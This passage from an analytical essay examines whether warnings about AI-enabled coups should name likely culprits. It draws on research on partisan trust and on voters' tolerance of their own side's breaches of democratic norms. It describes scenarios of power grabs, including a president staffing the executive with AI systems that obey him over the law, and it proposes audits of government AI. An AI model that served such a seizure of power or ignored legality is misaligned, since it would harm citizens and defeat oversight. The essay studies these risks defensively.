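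However, the message that Zhang's participants read both criticised one politician and endorsed his opponent, and the experiment can't show which of these reduced trust in the journal. Zhang suggests testing the criticism alone, which would be much closer to the case of a named suspect. The experiment is also limited because *Nature* is unusually prestigious, Biden supporters were over-represented in the sample, and Zhang questioned people only once, so nobody knows how long the loss of trust lasted.

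Milder expressions of politics also have a cost. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, showed 1,700 Americans invented profiles of academics, with posts based on real ones from Twitter. The posts made some of the academics look strongly or moderately partisan and others neutral. On average, respondents trusted the neutral ones most:

| Academic's apparent politics | Less credible than a neutral academic by | Respondents less willing to read the academic's opinions by |
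|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 10.7% |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results. Neutral academics were rated highest on average because neither party objected to them much, though neither especially favoured them. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic-leaning academics about equally and Republican-leaning ones lower. Republicans generally favoured academics who leaned moderately Republican. Neutrality therefore helps a writer who needs to persuade both parties, as the veil argument requires, but does little for one who only wants to rouse the president's opponents.

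Alabrese and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of political signals from that of politically charged research. Using profiles of economists, they found that Republicans trusted an economist less for sharing research that clashed with their views, even without a left-leaning signal, and less still with one. Leaving out names may therefore not keep a warning neutral. If one party comes to see research on presidential power as an attack on its president, an author who writes only "a head of state" may still lose that party's trust.

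Researchers may also overestimate how much credibility they would lose. The 128 scientists surveyed by Alabrese and colleagues expected a larger loss than the experiments had found. Someone who leaves out a name to protect his reputation could be making the same mistake.

Recommending a policy seems much safer than showing a party preference. Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2014 and published the results in 2017. According to Jacobs's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans read about an invented expert called Dave Wilson and then saw one of six Facebook posts by him. The mildest post reported a finding about carbon dioxide. Others discussed risks, weighed two policies against each other, or urged people to act without saying how. The last two recommended a particular policy.

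Wilson kept his credibility when he urged action and when he called for limits on emissions from power plants. He lost some only when he called for more nuclear power plants, which just over half of Americans opposed at the time. Kotcher and colleagues concluded that people may accept advocacy in general but object to a specific position.

Their results can't show that a scientist can safely name a dangerous politician. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation, in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, that they had not tested any openly partisan statement and that participants rated all of Wilson's posts as more scientific than political. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* adds that people might react differently to an opinion article, to an institution, or to a scientist who talks about something other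 than climate change. Unlike Wilson, Forethought is an institution and is warning about AI rather than climate change.

### Endorsing, advocating and accusing

A loyal supporter of one candidate can't agree with an endorsement of the other without changing sides, but supporters of either can accept a policy proposal. Naming a suspect means making a claim about a person, and how partisan that is depends on the claim. A writer could name a Republican, a Democrat and three chief executives in the same paragraph without telling anyone how to vote. But accusing someone of planning a coup is far more serious than saying that he mishandled a pandemic. The loss of trust from naming suspects might therefore be smaller or larger than the one Zhang measured.

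Zhang reconciles his results with Kotcher's using a scale that Simon Donner proposed in 2014. The more a scientist's statement depends on value judgements and the scientist's own worldview, the stronger the advocacy and the greater the risk of alienating people who disagree. Recommending a policy ranks lower than telling people how to vote. Accusations could fall almost anywhere on the scale. A claim about an executive's access would rank low because documents might settle it, while a claim about his intentions would rank high. Donner's scale therefore gives much more reason to avoid guessing at his intentions than to avoid describing his access.

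Across these experiments, readers tended to lose trust when a message clashed with a loyalty or opinion they already had. Of the findings, this one carries over most safely to warnings about AI. Naming a politician is likely to cause such a clash because tens of millions of people have voted for him. Most AI executives have no comparable following, so naming them should reduce trust less. Musk is an exception because he helped fund Trump's 2024 campaign and then worked in his administration.

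Research on party cues, the signals that tell people which party favours something, also suggests that politicians' names are especially divisive. For his article *Polarizing Cues* (2012), political scientist Stephen Nicholson ran survey experiments around the 2008 presidential election. He told some respondents that John McCain or Barack Obama supported a policy and told others nothing about either man's view. People did not favour a policy more when told that their own party's candidate supported it, but they favoured it less when told that the other party's candidate did. Politicians' names divided people in this way much more than party names did.

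Nicholson tested support for a policy, not reactions to an accusation, but naming a suspect can send the same kind of signal. Someone who reads that a safeguard is necessary because of President X learns which side wants it. If Nicholson's result applies here, "a Republican president" would put off fewer Republicans than the president's name would. That would be a reason to describe the suspect by role instead of by name, even for a writer willing to mention parties.

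These findings provide little evidence on whether the policy proposals of Davidson and colleagues need neutral wording. Recommending outside audits and rules for military AI is policy advocacy, which did not reduce Wilson's credibility unless the policy was unpopular. A report that recommended the same safeguards and also named an executive might lose some readers because of the name, but there is no evidence about how many.

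### Judging the author

Readers may also pay more attention to who wrote a warning than to how it is worded. The account in The Conversation offers some support for this. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he engaged in advocacy, so more cautious posts would not have won them over completely. Alabrese and colleagues found that an academic's political affiliation affected people's judgements more than any other feature of the profile, including seniority and university rank.

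In that experiment, the academics' own posts showed their political affiliation, but readers can also guess it from where someone has worked. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research for *AI-Enabled Coups* while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who has given tens of millions of dollars to help Democratic presidential candidates. A Republican who knows this might distrust the report even though it names no party. Davidson has also criticised Musk by name in a podcast interview, which a listener who admires Musk may remember when reading the report.

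Critics have already used the funding of AI safety work against it. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Critics complained that the fellows' concern with distant catastrophes could benefit the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the same network. They objected to the influence of wealthy donors and companies, but did not claim that the fellows worked for the Democrats.

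A more openly political attack came in October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to bring about regulation that would suit it. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, about how strange AI systems are and why people should fear them. The essay accused no politician of anything, but that neutrality did not protect it. Amodei replied several days later that AI should be a matter of "policy over politics" and listed subjects on which his company and the Trump administration agreed. He defended the company's record because Sacks had objected to its motives, not its wording.

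Attacks by officials and journalists don't show what ordinary readers think. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national panel of American adults to compare opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. People had the most negative opinion of AI scientists, but that opinion depended less on party than their opinions of the other two groups did. An AI researcher who warns of a coup therefore starts with rather little goodwill, but neither Republicans nor Democrats have yet dismissed him as a supporter of the other party.

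Even when readers judge a warning by its author's reputation, the message matters because what an organisation publishes gradually shapes that reputation. In Zhang's experiment, everyone judged the same journal, and reading about one editorial made Trump supporters trust it much less. Neutral wording can't hide who paid for a report, but it may keep the organisation from gaining a partisan reputation that would count against its next report.

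### Support from both sides

Two recent cases might suggest that warnings without named plotters already appeal across parties. In the first, Epoch TV, which belongs to the conservative newspaper The Epoch Times, aired an interview on 24 September 2026 with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Burg and Jekielek report in the newspaper that Kokotajlo warned that whoever controlled an army of superintelligent systems could control the country. He said that even if the companies kept their systems under control, power would be concentrated to an unprecedented degree in "a tiny group of people".

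He also rejected nationalising the industry, because it would shift power to the presidency, "and then you have to worry about that too". So a conservative outlet reported a warning about the presidency while a Republican held the office. People who favour describing roles rather than naming people would hope for roughly this result, since the warning would be much the same under a president of either party.

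The same article does name companies. It blames OpenAI's agents for the attack on Hugging Face and describes similar incidents involving Anthropic, Meta and Google. In covering Kokotajlo's proposals, it lists the leading companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and xAI. Like the report by Davidson and colleagues, it leaves only the possible plotters unnamed. If conservative viewers found Kokotajlo convincing, the named incidents may have persuaded them more than the unnamed plotters did, as the Engagious focus groups would suggest.

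The channel might have wanted him for many other reasons. He used to work at OpenAI, which was in the news. He also argued that slowing down American companies would slow down China, whose progress he says depends partly on theirs, and Engagious found that conservatives worried more than liberals about China gaining control of AI chips. The invitation also doesn't show that viewers believed him, and nobody knows how they would have reacted if he had named a president.

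The second case is the Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably. The signatories include Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed it.

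The signatures don't show that neutral wording brought people with such different politics together, though they probably would not have agreed on a list of suspects. The statement is about banning a technology, not about coups, and its introduction lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction, so Bannon and Rice may have signed for quite different reasons. Bannon has often attacked Musk by name, so a dislike of naming people can hardly explain why he signed. A version that accused Musk might have suited him just as well but driven others away. Nobody circulated such a version, and the published list doesn't show who refused to sign the existing one.

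A warning could also attract support from both parties regardless of its wording, because their voters already share concerns about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

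This agreement may not last. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* reports evidence that people's attitudes to AI are starting to follow their existing political preferences, and the Pew survey found that Republicans and Democrats differ widely in how much they trust the United States to regulate it. If opinion divides, naming politicians will probably do more damage to a warning's credibility across parties, and the experience of 2025 and 2026 will be a poor guide.

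The phrase "a tiny group of people" may also be less neutral than it looks. Talking Points Memo's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* suggests that some opposition to AI comes from resentment of the few very rich people who make the big decisions about it. If so, the phrase may appeal to both left and right because readers already have people in mind. A Democrat who pictures Musk and a Republican who pictures Altman could both agree with the warning. Researchers comparing "a small group" with a real name would need to ask readers whom they had imagined.

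## Does support for a neutral rule survive when one's own side breaks it?

Readers who picture different culprits can all agree that no small group should seize power, but a voter who agrees has not agreed to anything about a leader he supports. If that leader later starts doing what the warning described, the voter has to recognise it and then side with people he has opposed for years. Neutral wording may help win agreement to the rule, but a safeguard that relies on public support also needs voters to recognise when their own leader breaks it.

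Political scientists have measured this gap for the ordinary rules of democracy, mostly in the United States, but apparently not for rules about AI.

### How voters judge their own side

For *Democracy in America?* (2020), Graham and Svolik asked 1,691 Americans in the late summer of 2018 to choose between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed in party, policies, age and profession. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, for example that a governor from his party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed. Graham and Svolik assigned these positions at random, so the votes candidates lost by holding them show how much people cared about such positions.

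Across all pairs of candidates, an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share from 50% to 38.3%. In pairs that resembled real elections, where party and policy usually go together, the loss was only 3.5 points. When a Democrat faced a Republican and both respected democratic rules, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate held an undemocratic position, 54.8% still did, so only about 13% of the people who would otherwise have voted for their party's candidate stopped doing so. The double standard was about equally strong among Democrats and Republicans.

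These voters knew that the practices the candidates endorsed were undemocratic. One to three weeks earlier, the vast majority had called them that when rating a list of practices. Of the breaches in the experiment, they punished restrictions on freedom of assembly and expansions of executive power the least. A president with an obedient AI workforce would be trying to expand executive power.

Graham and Svolik found a similar pattern in a real election. On the eve of Montana's 2017 special election for Congress, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast on election day. Only politically moderate precincts turned against him.

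Krishnarajan (2023) argues in *Rationalizing Democracy* that many voters don't see a breach when it comes with policies they want. Another explanation is that they see the breach and accept it to get those policies. In late 2020, he showed about 3,300 Americans short descriptions of something a senator had done or proposed. Some senators did something ordinary, such as hosting a dinner for a group that wanted more immigration. Others also promised the group a veto over immigration laws in return for campaign donations. Each description had a counterpart with the politics reversed, so that the group wanted less immigration.

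Among left-wing respondents, 62% thought the right-wing breaches were very undemocratic, but only 36% thought so of the matching left-wing ones. Among right-wing respondents, 51% thought the left-wing breaches were very undemocratic, but only 27% thought so of the right-wing ones.

The senators in these descriptions had no names or stated party, but readers inferred each senator's side from the policy alone and judged the senator accordingly. So an author who writes "a head of state" should not expect readers to judge impartially once they know what he is using his AI systems for.

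Respondents still favoured their own side when they judged the senator by a standard they had chosen in advance. Before reading the descriptions, they picked the feature of democracy that mattered most to them, such as free elections or a free press, and Krishnarajan later asked them to judge the senator by that feature. He found a similar bias in surveys of more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies, although the pattern was inconsistent in Israel and only partly held in Taiwan, Tunisia and India. People in old, well-functioning democracies showed less of this bias than people in countries where democracy had recently weakened.

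More recent experiments complicate his explanation. Petrova (2026), in *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party*, describes two by the political scientist Paul Teas. In the first, 980 Americans read about officials who broke democratic norms, for instance by drastically cutting the time allowed for postal voting. Supporters of both parties objected less when the breach helped their side. But Republicans rated the helpful breaches as fair, not as more democratic, which suggests that some people know their side is bending the rules and consider this a normal part of politics.

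Republicans also responded more strongly than Democrats to a partisan advantage in that experiment. The second experiment tested different breaches on 1,372 people, and the two parties responded almost identically. In one of the new breaches, a president labelled a political group as terrorist so that its members could not run for office. Teas attributes the earlier difference to postal voting, which party leaders had spent years attacking or defending. If he is right, an AI safeguard that both parties support today could lose that support once their leaders fight over it.

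Some of the disagreement may be sincere. PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?* reports on a study of another possible explanation, that people have different ideas of what democracy is, and notes that research on partisan leniency has given mixed results. The remedy depends on the explanation. People who don't recognize a breach may need a clearer rule, but those who recognize it and don't mind need a reason to care more about the rule than about winning.

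Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay (2022), in *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat*, asked people about hypothetical situations with their own party in or out of power. People were more willing to support breaches of democratic norms when their party was in power, especially if they were strong partisans or felt threatened by the other side. An early version of the paper, *Democratic Hypocrisy* (2020), also reports that Republicans were more willing than Democrats to support such breaches, whichever party held power.

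The same three researchers then studied real presidents in *It's Not Just Trump* (Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits, 2024), using surveys from 2006 to 2021 that asked whether a president could ever be justified in shutting down Congress. About 11% of people whose party was out of the White House said yes, compared with about 27% of those whose party held it. The gap between the two groups was about 10 points under unified government and 27 under divided government, when the president's opponents controlled at least one chamber of Congress.

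The most direct evidence comes from a panel survey of the same people before and after the 2020 election. Goldman, Drutman and Pocasangre (2024), in *Democracy Hypocrisy*, report that in September 2020, 81% of Republicans thought it important for the loser of an election to acknowledge the winner. After Donald Trump lost, 53% of those same Republicans said it was appropriate for him never to concede, and 43% approved of Republican legislators reassigning votes to him. Many of them presumably believed he had won, so they could still support the rule while denying that it applied to him. The election did not test Democrats in the same way, because their candidate won.

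### Voters who do object

Many voters still object to breaches. In surveys that Littvay and colleagues ran in 2020 and 2021, most respondents rejected every breach on a list of sixteen except governing by executive order. According to a University of Rochester summary, the political scientists of Bright Line Watch found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all punished candidates for certain breaches, such as violations of judicial independence, by 4 to 13 points, while belonging to the voter's own party was worth about 19 points. In a Gallup study that Ritter and Lall describe in *Democratic Norms*, 20% of partisans would generally tolerate a norm-breaking candidate of their own party, 35% would not, and the rest fell in between.

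A small minority can decide a close election. A candidate who would have won by 53% to 47% loses by one point if 3.5% of voters switch to his opponent. But voters can't punish a president who is not standing again, or anyone after a coup that ends elections.

*Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (Braley, Lenz and Adjodah, 2023) presents evidence that people support undemocratic behaviour partly because they expect their opponents to undermine democracy first. AI could strengthen this expectation, since each party could claim that the other will build an obedient AI workforce as soon as it gets the chance.

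### A system that "only enforces the law"

Davidson and colleagues propose, among other rules, that government AI should not serve partisan interests. Hardly anyone would object to this rule in the abstract. But suppose a future American tax authority uses an AI system to find charities that illegally campaign for political candidates. In its first year, the system flags 400 charities, 320 of which lean towards the opposition. The president says the system is only enforcing the law.

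The president's opponents would point out that four-fifths of the targets are on their side. His supporters might reply that 8,000 of the country's 10,000 politically active charities lean toward the opposition, so the system has flagged 4% of each group. Both sets of figures could be correct, but equal rates would not prove that the system was fair. If charities friendly to the president break the law twice as often, a fair system should flag them at twice the rate. To find out, somebody would have to investigate a random sample of the charities that the system passed over, and the agency best placed to do this works for the president.

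They would also disagree about the law. Since 1998, US law has forbidden a president to ask the tax authority to audit a particular taxpayer. This president named nobody and only said which kinds of charity the system should examine first. His supporters could add that every administration sets priorities, because no agency has enough staff to pursue every offence. His opponents could answer that this reason no longer applies once an AI system can examine every charity in the country, and that a narrow enough category amounts to a list of names.

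The rule is ambiguous about motive. It could forbid officials to design a system with the aim of helping a party, or to use any system that does help one, whatever they intended. Under the first reading, whether the president broke the rule depends on what he wanted. Suppose his written instruction was to start with organisations that register voters. A supporter would see a sensible place to look for illegal campaigning, while an opponent would see an attempt to reduce turnout among people who vote against the president. The system's logs would show the instruction but probably not the reason for it.

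Something similar has happened without AI. In 2013, the tax authority's inspector general found that staff had singled out applications for tax exemption using terms such as "Tea Party", the name of a conservative movement. The Justice Department later found mismanagement but no evidence of a political motive that would support a prosecution. In 2017, the inspector general reported that staff had also used terms associated with left-wing groups. Years of investigation established which terms staff had used, but people could still disagree about whether the staff had been persecuting conservatives.

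A narrower rule would leave less to argue about. For example, it could require auditors to give the system each file twice, changing only the signs of which party the charity favours, and to publish how often the result changes. Krishnarajan gave his respondents much the same test. The audit would catch a system that treats similar charities differently, but not a president who enforces this law energetically and ignores another that his friends break.

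A clear test result might not convince the president's supporters either. Krishnarajan found more partisan bias in reactions to flagrant violations, such as banning certain people from running for office, than in reactions to minor ones. But auditors, judges and legislators could act on the result even if most of the president's voters dismissed it.

### People who can act without the voters

Safeguards can rest on people other than voters. A court can order the government to release the audit, and the company that supplies the system can refuse to remove a restriction in its contract. Legislators can withhold money, and staff can report an instruction or decline to carry it out. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand helps these people because they can cite it instead of their own opinion of the president.

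The Saturday Night Massacre shows how support for a neutral rule can survive when one's own side breaks it. Before Elliot Richardson became attorney general in 1973, he promised the Senate that he would keep the Watergate prosecutor independent and dismiss him only for extraordinary improprieties. When Nixon ordered the dismissal that October, Richardson cited his promise and resigned. His deputy also refused. The third official in line carried out the order, but a federal judge ruled it illegal within a month, and public anger forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. Nixon resigned in August 1974 because Republican leaders in Congress told him he had too few votes there to survive, although only about a third of Republicans were telling pollsters that he should be removed.

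Richardson's promise was much more specific than a rule against serving partisan interests. It covered one prosecutor and one kind of decision, and he had made it publicly a few months earlier. Officials who want a similar standard for AI would have to write down which orders they will refuse.

There is some evidence that officials are more reliable than the public. *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators' Support for Undemocratic Practices* (2023) reports that state legislators supported undemocratic practices much less than ordinary Americans did. But they greatly overestimated how undemocratic the other party's voters were, so they may share the fear that the other side will break democratic rules first. Their answers to a researcher may also differ from their votes when a president from their own party is watching.

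Legislators can't ignore voters altogether. A legislator who opposes their party's president may face a primary challenge, in which the party's supporters choose its candidate. Graham and Svolik found that supporters of the other party were the most willing to punish an undemocratic candidate in a primary, but most states don't let them vote in that primary.

Davidson and colleagues describe how other checks might fail. In one of their scenarios, a popular president wants AI systems throughout the executive branch that put his directives first and only minimally check whether they are legal. The media protest and officials resign, but he goes ahead and pressures the courts into allowing it. Nixon had to find a person to replace each official who refused, but this president can fill the vacancies with loyal AI systems. Resignation is therefore a much weaker protest once AI can do the job.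 Staff may do more good by refusing to approve the system while it still needs their approval.

### Testing whether prior agreement helps

The panel of Republicans can't show whether agreeing to a rule beforehand does any good. The 47% who did not say that Trump could refuse to concede forever may have been influenced by what they had said in September, or they might have answered the same way without it. The earlier ratings in Graham and Svolik's experiment leave the same question open because all the respondents gave them, so there was no comparison group.

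*Party over Democracy?* comes closest to an answer. It reports two experiments in which some participants stated their support for democratic principles before judging politicians who violated them. Others read an explanation of how a politician from their own party had violated a principle, for example by banning his opponents' public gatherings. Neither method had a significant effect on a group of students, nearly all of whom opposed the undemocratic politicians anyway. In a representative sample of American partisans, both methods reduced support for such politicians, and the explanation had the larger effect. The effects were fairly small, and the researchers concluded that some Americans knowingly put party first.

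This modestly supports agreeing on rules early, and gives somewhat stronger support for having someone point out a breach when it happens. But participants stated their principles and judged the politicians in the same survey, whereas a rule about government AI might have to influence people years after they accepted it, when a leader they like has given them reasons to make an exception.

A better experiment would ask a randomly chosen half of a large group of partisans to endorse a specific rule, such as the test with the altered charity files. A year later, everyone would read about a president who had broken the rule, either from their own party or from the opposing one. Half of each group would first see a reminder of the rule. If 40% of people normally condemn their own side's president and having endorsed the rule raises this to 45%, the experiment would need about 1,500 people in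 each comparison group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

They should also check whether endorsing the rule beforehand makes people more even-handed. If it made people more likely to condemn the other party's president but not their own, it would have widened the double standard.

Evidence about officials would be more valuable, because much of the protection depends on them. Researchers could invite a random half of state legislators to sign a public commitment on government AI, then compare how the two halves vote when a governor of their own party breaks it. Such breaches may be rare, so the answer could take years. In the meantime, researchers could compare states that adopt the same rule at different times, although officials in the first states to adopt it may be the ones who would have resisted a breach anyway.

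## When does leaving out names read as evasion?

Legislators who have promised to enforce a rule about government AI still need someone to tell them when a particular governor has broken it. They can't learn that from a warning about what "a head of state" might do, and some readers will suspect that the writer knows more than he is willing to write down.

The suspicion of evasion would be fair if the writer had evidence against a particular person. Suppose a researcher learns that a minister has ordered a government AI system to follow his instructions even when a court forbids it, and then publishes a report on the risks that ministers in general pose. Readers will suspect every minister, though nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. Parliament may spend two years on a general law when a committee could have questioned the minister within a week. He can even welcome the report, since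 it puts no more pressure on him than on anyone else.

Some invented figures show how misleading it can be to suspect everyone equally. Each of the ten project leaders again has a 1% chance of attempting a coup, and one of them dismisses his company's outside auditors. Perhaps 80% of leaders who planned a coup would do that, but so would 10% of those who didn't, because auditors are expensive and slow. The chance that this leader is a plotter is then (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 7.5%. For each of the nine who kept their auditors, it falls to about 0.2%. The one leader now accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total risk, so an investigator with time to examine only one company should choose his. But because there is still a more than 92% chance that he isn't planning a coup, the evidence justifies publishing his name alongside what he did, not calling him a plotter.

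An author who knows about the dismissal and still writes only of "project leaders" is being evasive. Nothing Davidson and colleagues have published suggests they had such evidence in April 2025.

### Who has made the charge?

No critic seems to have accused Davidson and colleagues of evasion in print. When Davidson announced the report online, commenters worried about hackers who might take control from a trusted few, and argued over whether a human dictator would be worse than a rogue AI. One wrote that the main reason for developing AI is to make coups possible. That commenter assigned developers the intentions that Davidson and colleagues decline to guess at, but gave no evidence and named nobody either.

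Some readers have added a name themselves. Coffey's personal newsletter, *AI Endgame*, passes on the report's recommendations and tells readers to watch the "AI oligarchs", with Elon Musk and his companies as the example. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, applies the idea of an AI-enabled coup to Anthropic, which had just developed a model it considered too dangerous for public release. The writer argues that the model makes some routes to a coup more plausible because fewer people would be needed to cause targeted disruption. Neither writer complains that the report left the name out. Both treat it as a general account that anyone can apply to a case, which is reasonable, though the quality of the result depends on the evidence each reader brings.

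A published objection about timing comes closer to the charge of evasion. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) urge policymakers and developers to treat AI-enabled authoritarianism as a current risk, not one that depends on how the most advanced models develop. They cite the Forethought report at that point, apparently as an example of the view they want to correct. They don't object to its lack of names, and they thank Rose Hadshar, one of its three authors, for her feedback on their own study. Paul Nemitz, a former European Commission official, makes a more general complaint about delay in a Tech Policy Press interview, *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*. He and his co-authors argue in a new book that three decades of too little regulation produced today's concentrations of wealth and power, which would mean that a warning about what somebody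 might do in 2030 comes late.

Critics of AI safety work in general make a different complaint. Salvaggio (2025), in *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, writes that years of lobbying about "existential risks" have led legislators to see AI as a security threat that only Silicon Valley's technical elite can control, and that this elite will therefore benefit from any crisis. He was writing two months before the Forethought report and criticizing warnings that AI itself might destroy humanity. A company can benefit from a vague warning like that by offering to protect the public. It would have more trouble benefiting from a report that lists its chief executive among the most likely suspects, even without naming him.

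### A coup with a cast list

Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, published his essay twenty days after Donald Trump's second inauguration. He says a coup is already under way in the federal agencies, "cubicle by cubicle". In a section headed "The Cast", he gives the lead role to Musk, who was then running the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). He also names Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer in charge of technology services at the General Services Administration, and three other Trump appointees: David Sacks, Russell Vought and Michael Kratsios.

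Davidson and colleagues worry about AI that outperforms the best human experts, while Salvaggio thinks bad AI would be enough. In his account, an administration first claims that a chatbot can do the work of civil servants. People only have to believe this until the civil servants have left, taking with them the knowledge and values that shaped the agency. Whoever writes the chatbot's standing instructions can then use the agency for any purpose. If the system fails, its makers benefit again because nobody else can repair it. Eventually, software decides how to spend money that Congress has allotted, and officials cite security or trade secrets when Congress asks how it works. Salvaggio says this handover would be the first sign that the coup is complete.

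Events have borne out much of what he said about staff and data. The General Services Administration launched its chatbot in March 2025, and in the same month Trump ordered agencies to share their data with one another. The foreign aid agency USAID closed in July, and the federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth over the year. ProPublica reported in June that a DOGE engineer had used AI to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs might cancel. The tool had valued some of them at $34 million when they were worth as little as $35,000. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Essays*, an archive of his articles, notes that in April 2026 the administration disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, 70% more than its predecessor had listed in its final year. He and his co-author Nathan Sanders say the list includes plans to hand over sensitive functions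 to AI.

The evidence for the later steps is weaker. Most of the federal employees who left had resigned or retired, and there is little evidence that software took over their decisions. The count of 3,611 includes plans as well as working systems, and doesn't show how many of them replaced anyone's judgement. No automated system is known to have taken over Congress's power to allot money. Administration officials withheld funds that Congress had voted, but they did it themselves and fairly openly. The national crisis that Salvaggio expected from AI-written government software hasn't arrived either, as far as anyone outside the government can tell.

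Salvaggio was also too dismissive of the technology. He predicted that OpenAI might "once again claim to reach PhD-level intelligence" as part of a sales pitch built on a delusion. By August 2026, Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi, while arguing against exaggerated claims, accepted that AI was producing mathematical results at the level of PhD researchers. Salvaggio's case for keeping civil servants therefore has to rest on a point he makes at the end of his essay, that no computer system should replace the voice of voters, however well it works.

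Later events support the usual replies to people who want names. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and quarrelled with Trump within days. In November, the head of the federal personnel office said that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. A reader who had learned in February that the danger was Musk might have relaxed in June, but the government went on adopting AI without him. Salvaggio had seen this problem and wrote near the end of his piece that the coup came from beliefs common in Silicon Valley, not just from the alliance of two men, but readers probably remember the names better than that qualification.

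Naming people also invites argument about them. Salvaggio advises Democratic members of Congress on how to avoid looking like defenders of waste, and offers Republicans no reason to join them. A Republican who dislikes software deciding how to spend public money would have to accept an attack on his president to get to the argument. That may not have bothered Salvaggio, who was trying to rouse opposition at a particular moment. Names that go out of date do little harm in a magazine essay about that month's events, but they do more in a report that researchers will cite for years. If Davidson and colleagues had named Musk as the head of DOGE in April 2025, they would have had to correct the text within two months.

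On the other hand, Salvaggio's essay is easy to check because he said which people would do what in which agencies. A reader in 2026 can mark each claim as right, wrong or still open. Nobody can do that with a story about an unnamed head of state and his robots. Leaving out names looks evasive partly because the author can then hardly ever be wrong about a particular person.

### Naming governments and systems

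Other writers name governments. In "The AI Autocrat", published in Foreign Affairs on 1 October 2026, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and Schneier begin with Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor who ran onto the set of a Russian news programme in March 2022 with a sign against the war in Ukraine. In October 2024, Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian network RT, said that a growing number of its presenters were generated by AI, which leaves fewer people who could protest on air as Ovsyannikova did.

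Gunitsky and Schneier use these examples to explain why dictators want AI. A ruler needs capable officials, but they are also the best placed to betray him, so he often settles for loyal fools and governs badly. AI could help him watch his officials more closely or do without them. Gunitsky and Schneier agree with Davidson and colleagues that a ruler with fewer human helpers has fewer people who can refuse him. But Gunitsky and Schneier argue that he will then depend on the few engineers who maintain his systems, and that they could delay a warning or switch off a camera feed on the day of a revolt.

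A named case can also correct a general prediction. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that autocrats with AI surveillance will root out officials who leak, work slowly or refuse to cooperate, unless democracies change their laws. China has tried something close to this. Its Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. This shows that the bureaucracy in at least one autocracy could resist surveillance, which a description of autocrats in general could not have shown.

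An American journal risks little by naming Moscow and Beijing, because few of its readers will take offence. An author who names foreign dictators but switches to "a head of state" for his own country may look more evasive than one who names nobody. That isn't a fair charge against Schneier, who criticises the Trump administration by name elsewhere. But in Harvard Gazette's *What if we used AI to strengthen democracy?* (2026), he speaks of technology that serves "a bunch of white male tech billionaires in Silicon Valley". Because he names nobody, he makes no claim about any one person that a reader could check, yet the phrase will still annoy many people, some of whom have done nothing wrong.

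Sania and colleagues chose a more systematic approach. They looked for systems that met four conditions. There had to be credible evidence that the system used machine learning or other advanced statistics, and it had to serve surveillance, predictive policing or the control of information. The systems had to come from different kinds of political regime, as rated by the research institute V-Dem and the advocacy organisation Freedom House. Finally, there had to be enough public information in English to follow each system from the first idea to its present state. They settled on six:

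| System | Where | What Sania and colleagues report | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety licence-plate cameras | United States | Police must log a reason for each search, but often write something too vague to audit | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Officers have wide discretion, under a patchwork of recommendations | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck, which looked for welfare fraud | Amsterdam | In tests, it was more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants wrongly | The city shut it down |
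| Lavender, which identifies people as militants | Israel and Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target | Reportedly out of use, but nobody has confirmed this |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | It gathers data on Uyghurs and selects people for detention by arbitrary signs | Expanding |
| Sfera, which lets passengers pay by face | Moscow metro | By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents for protesting | Expanding |

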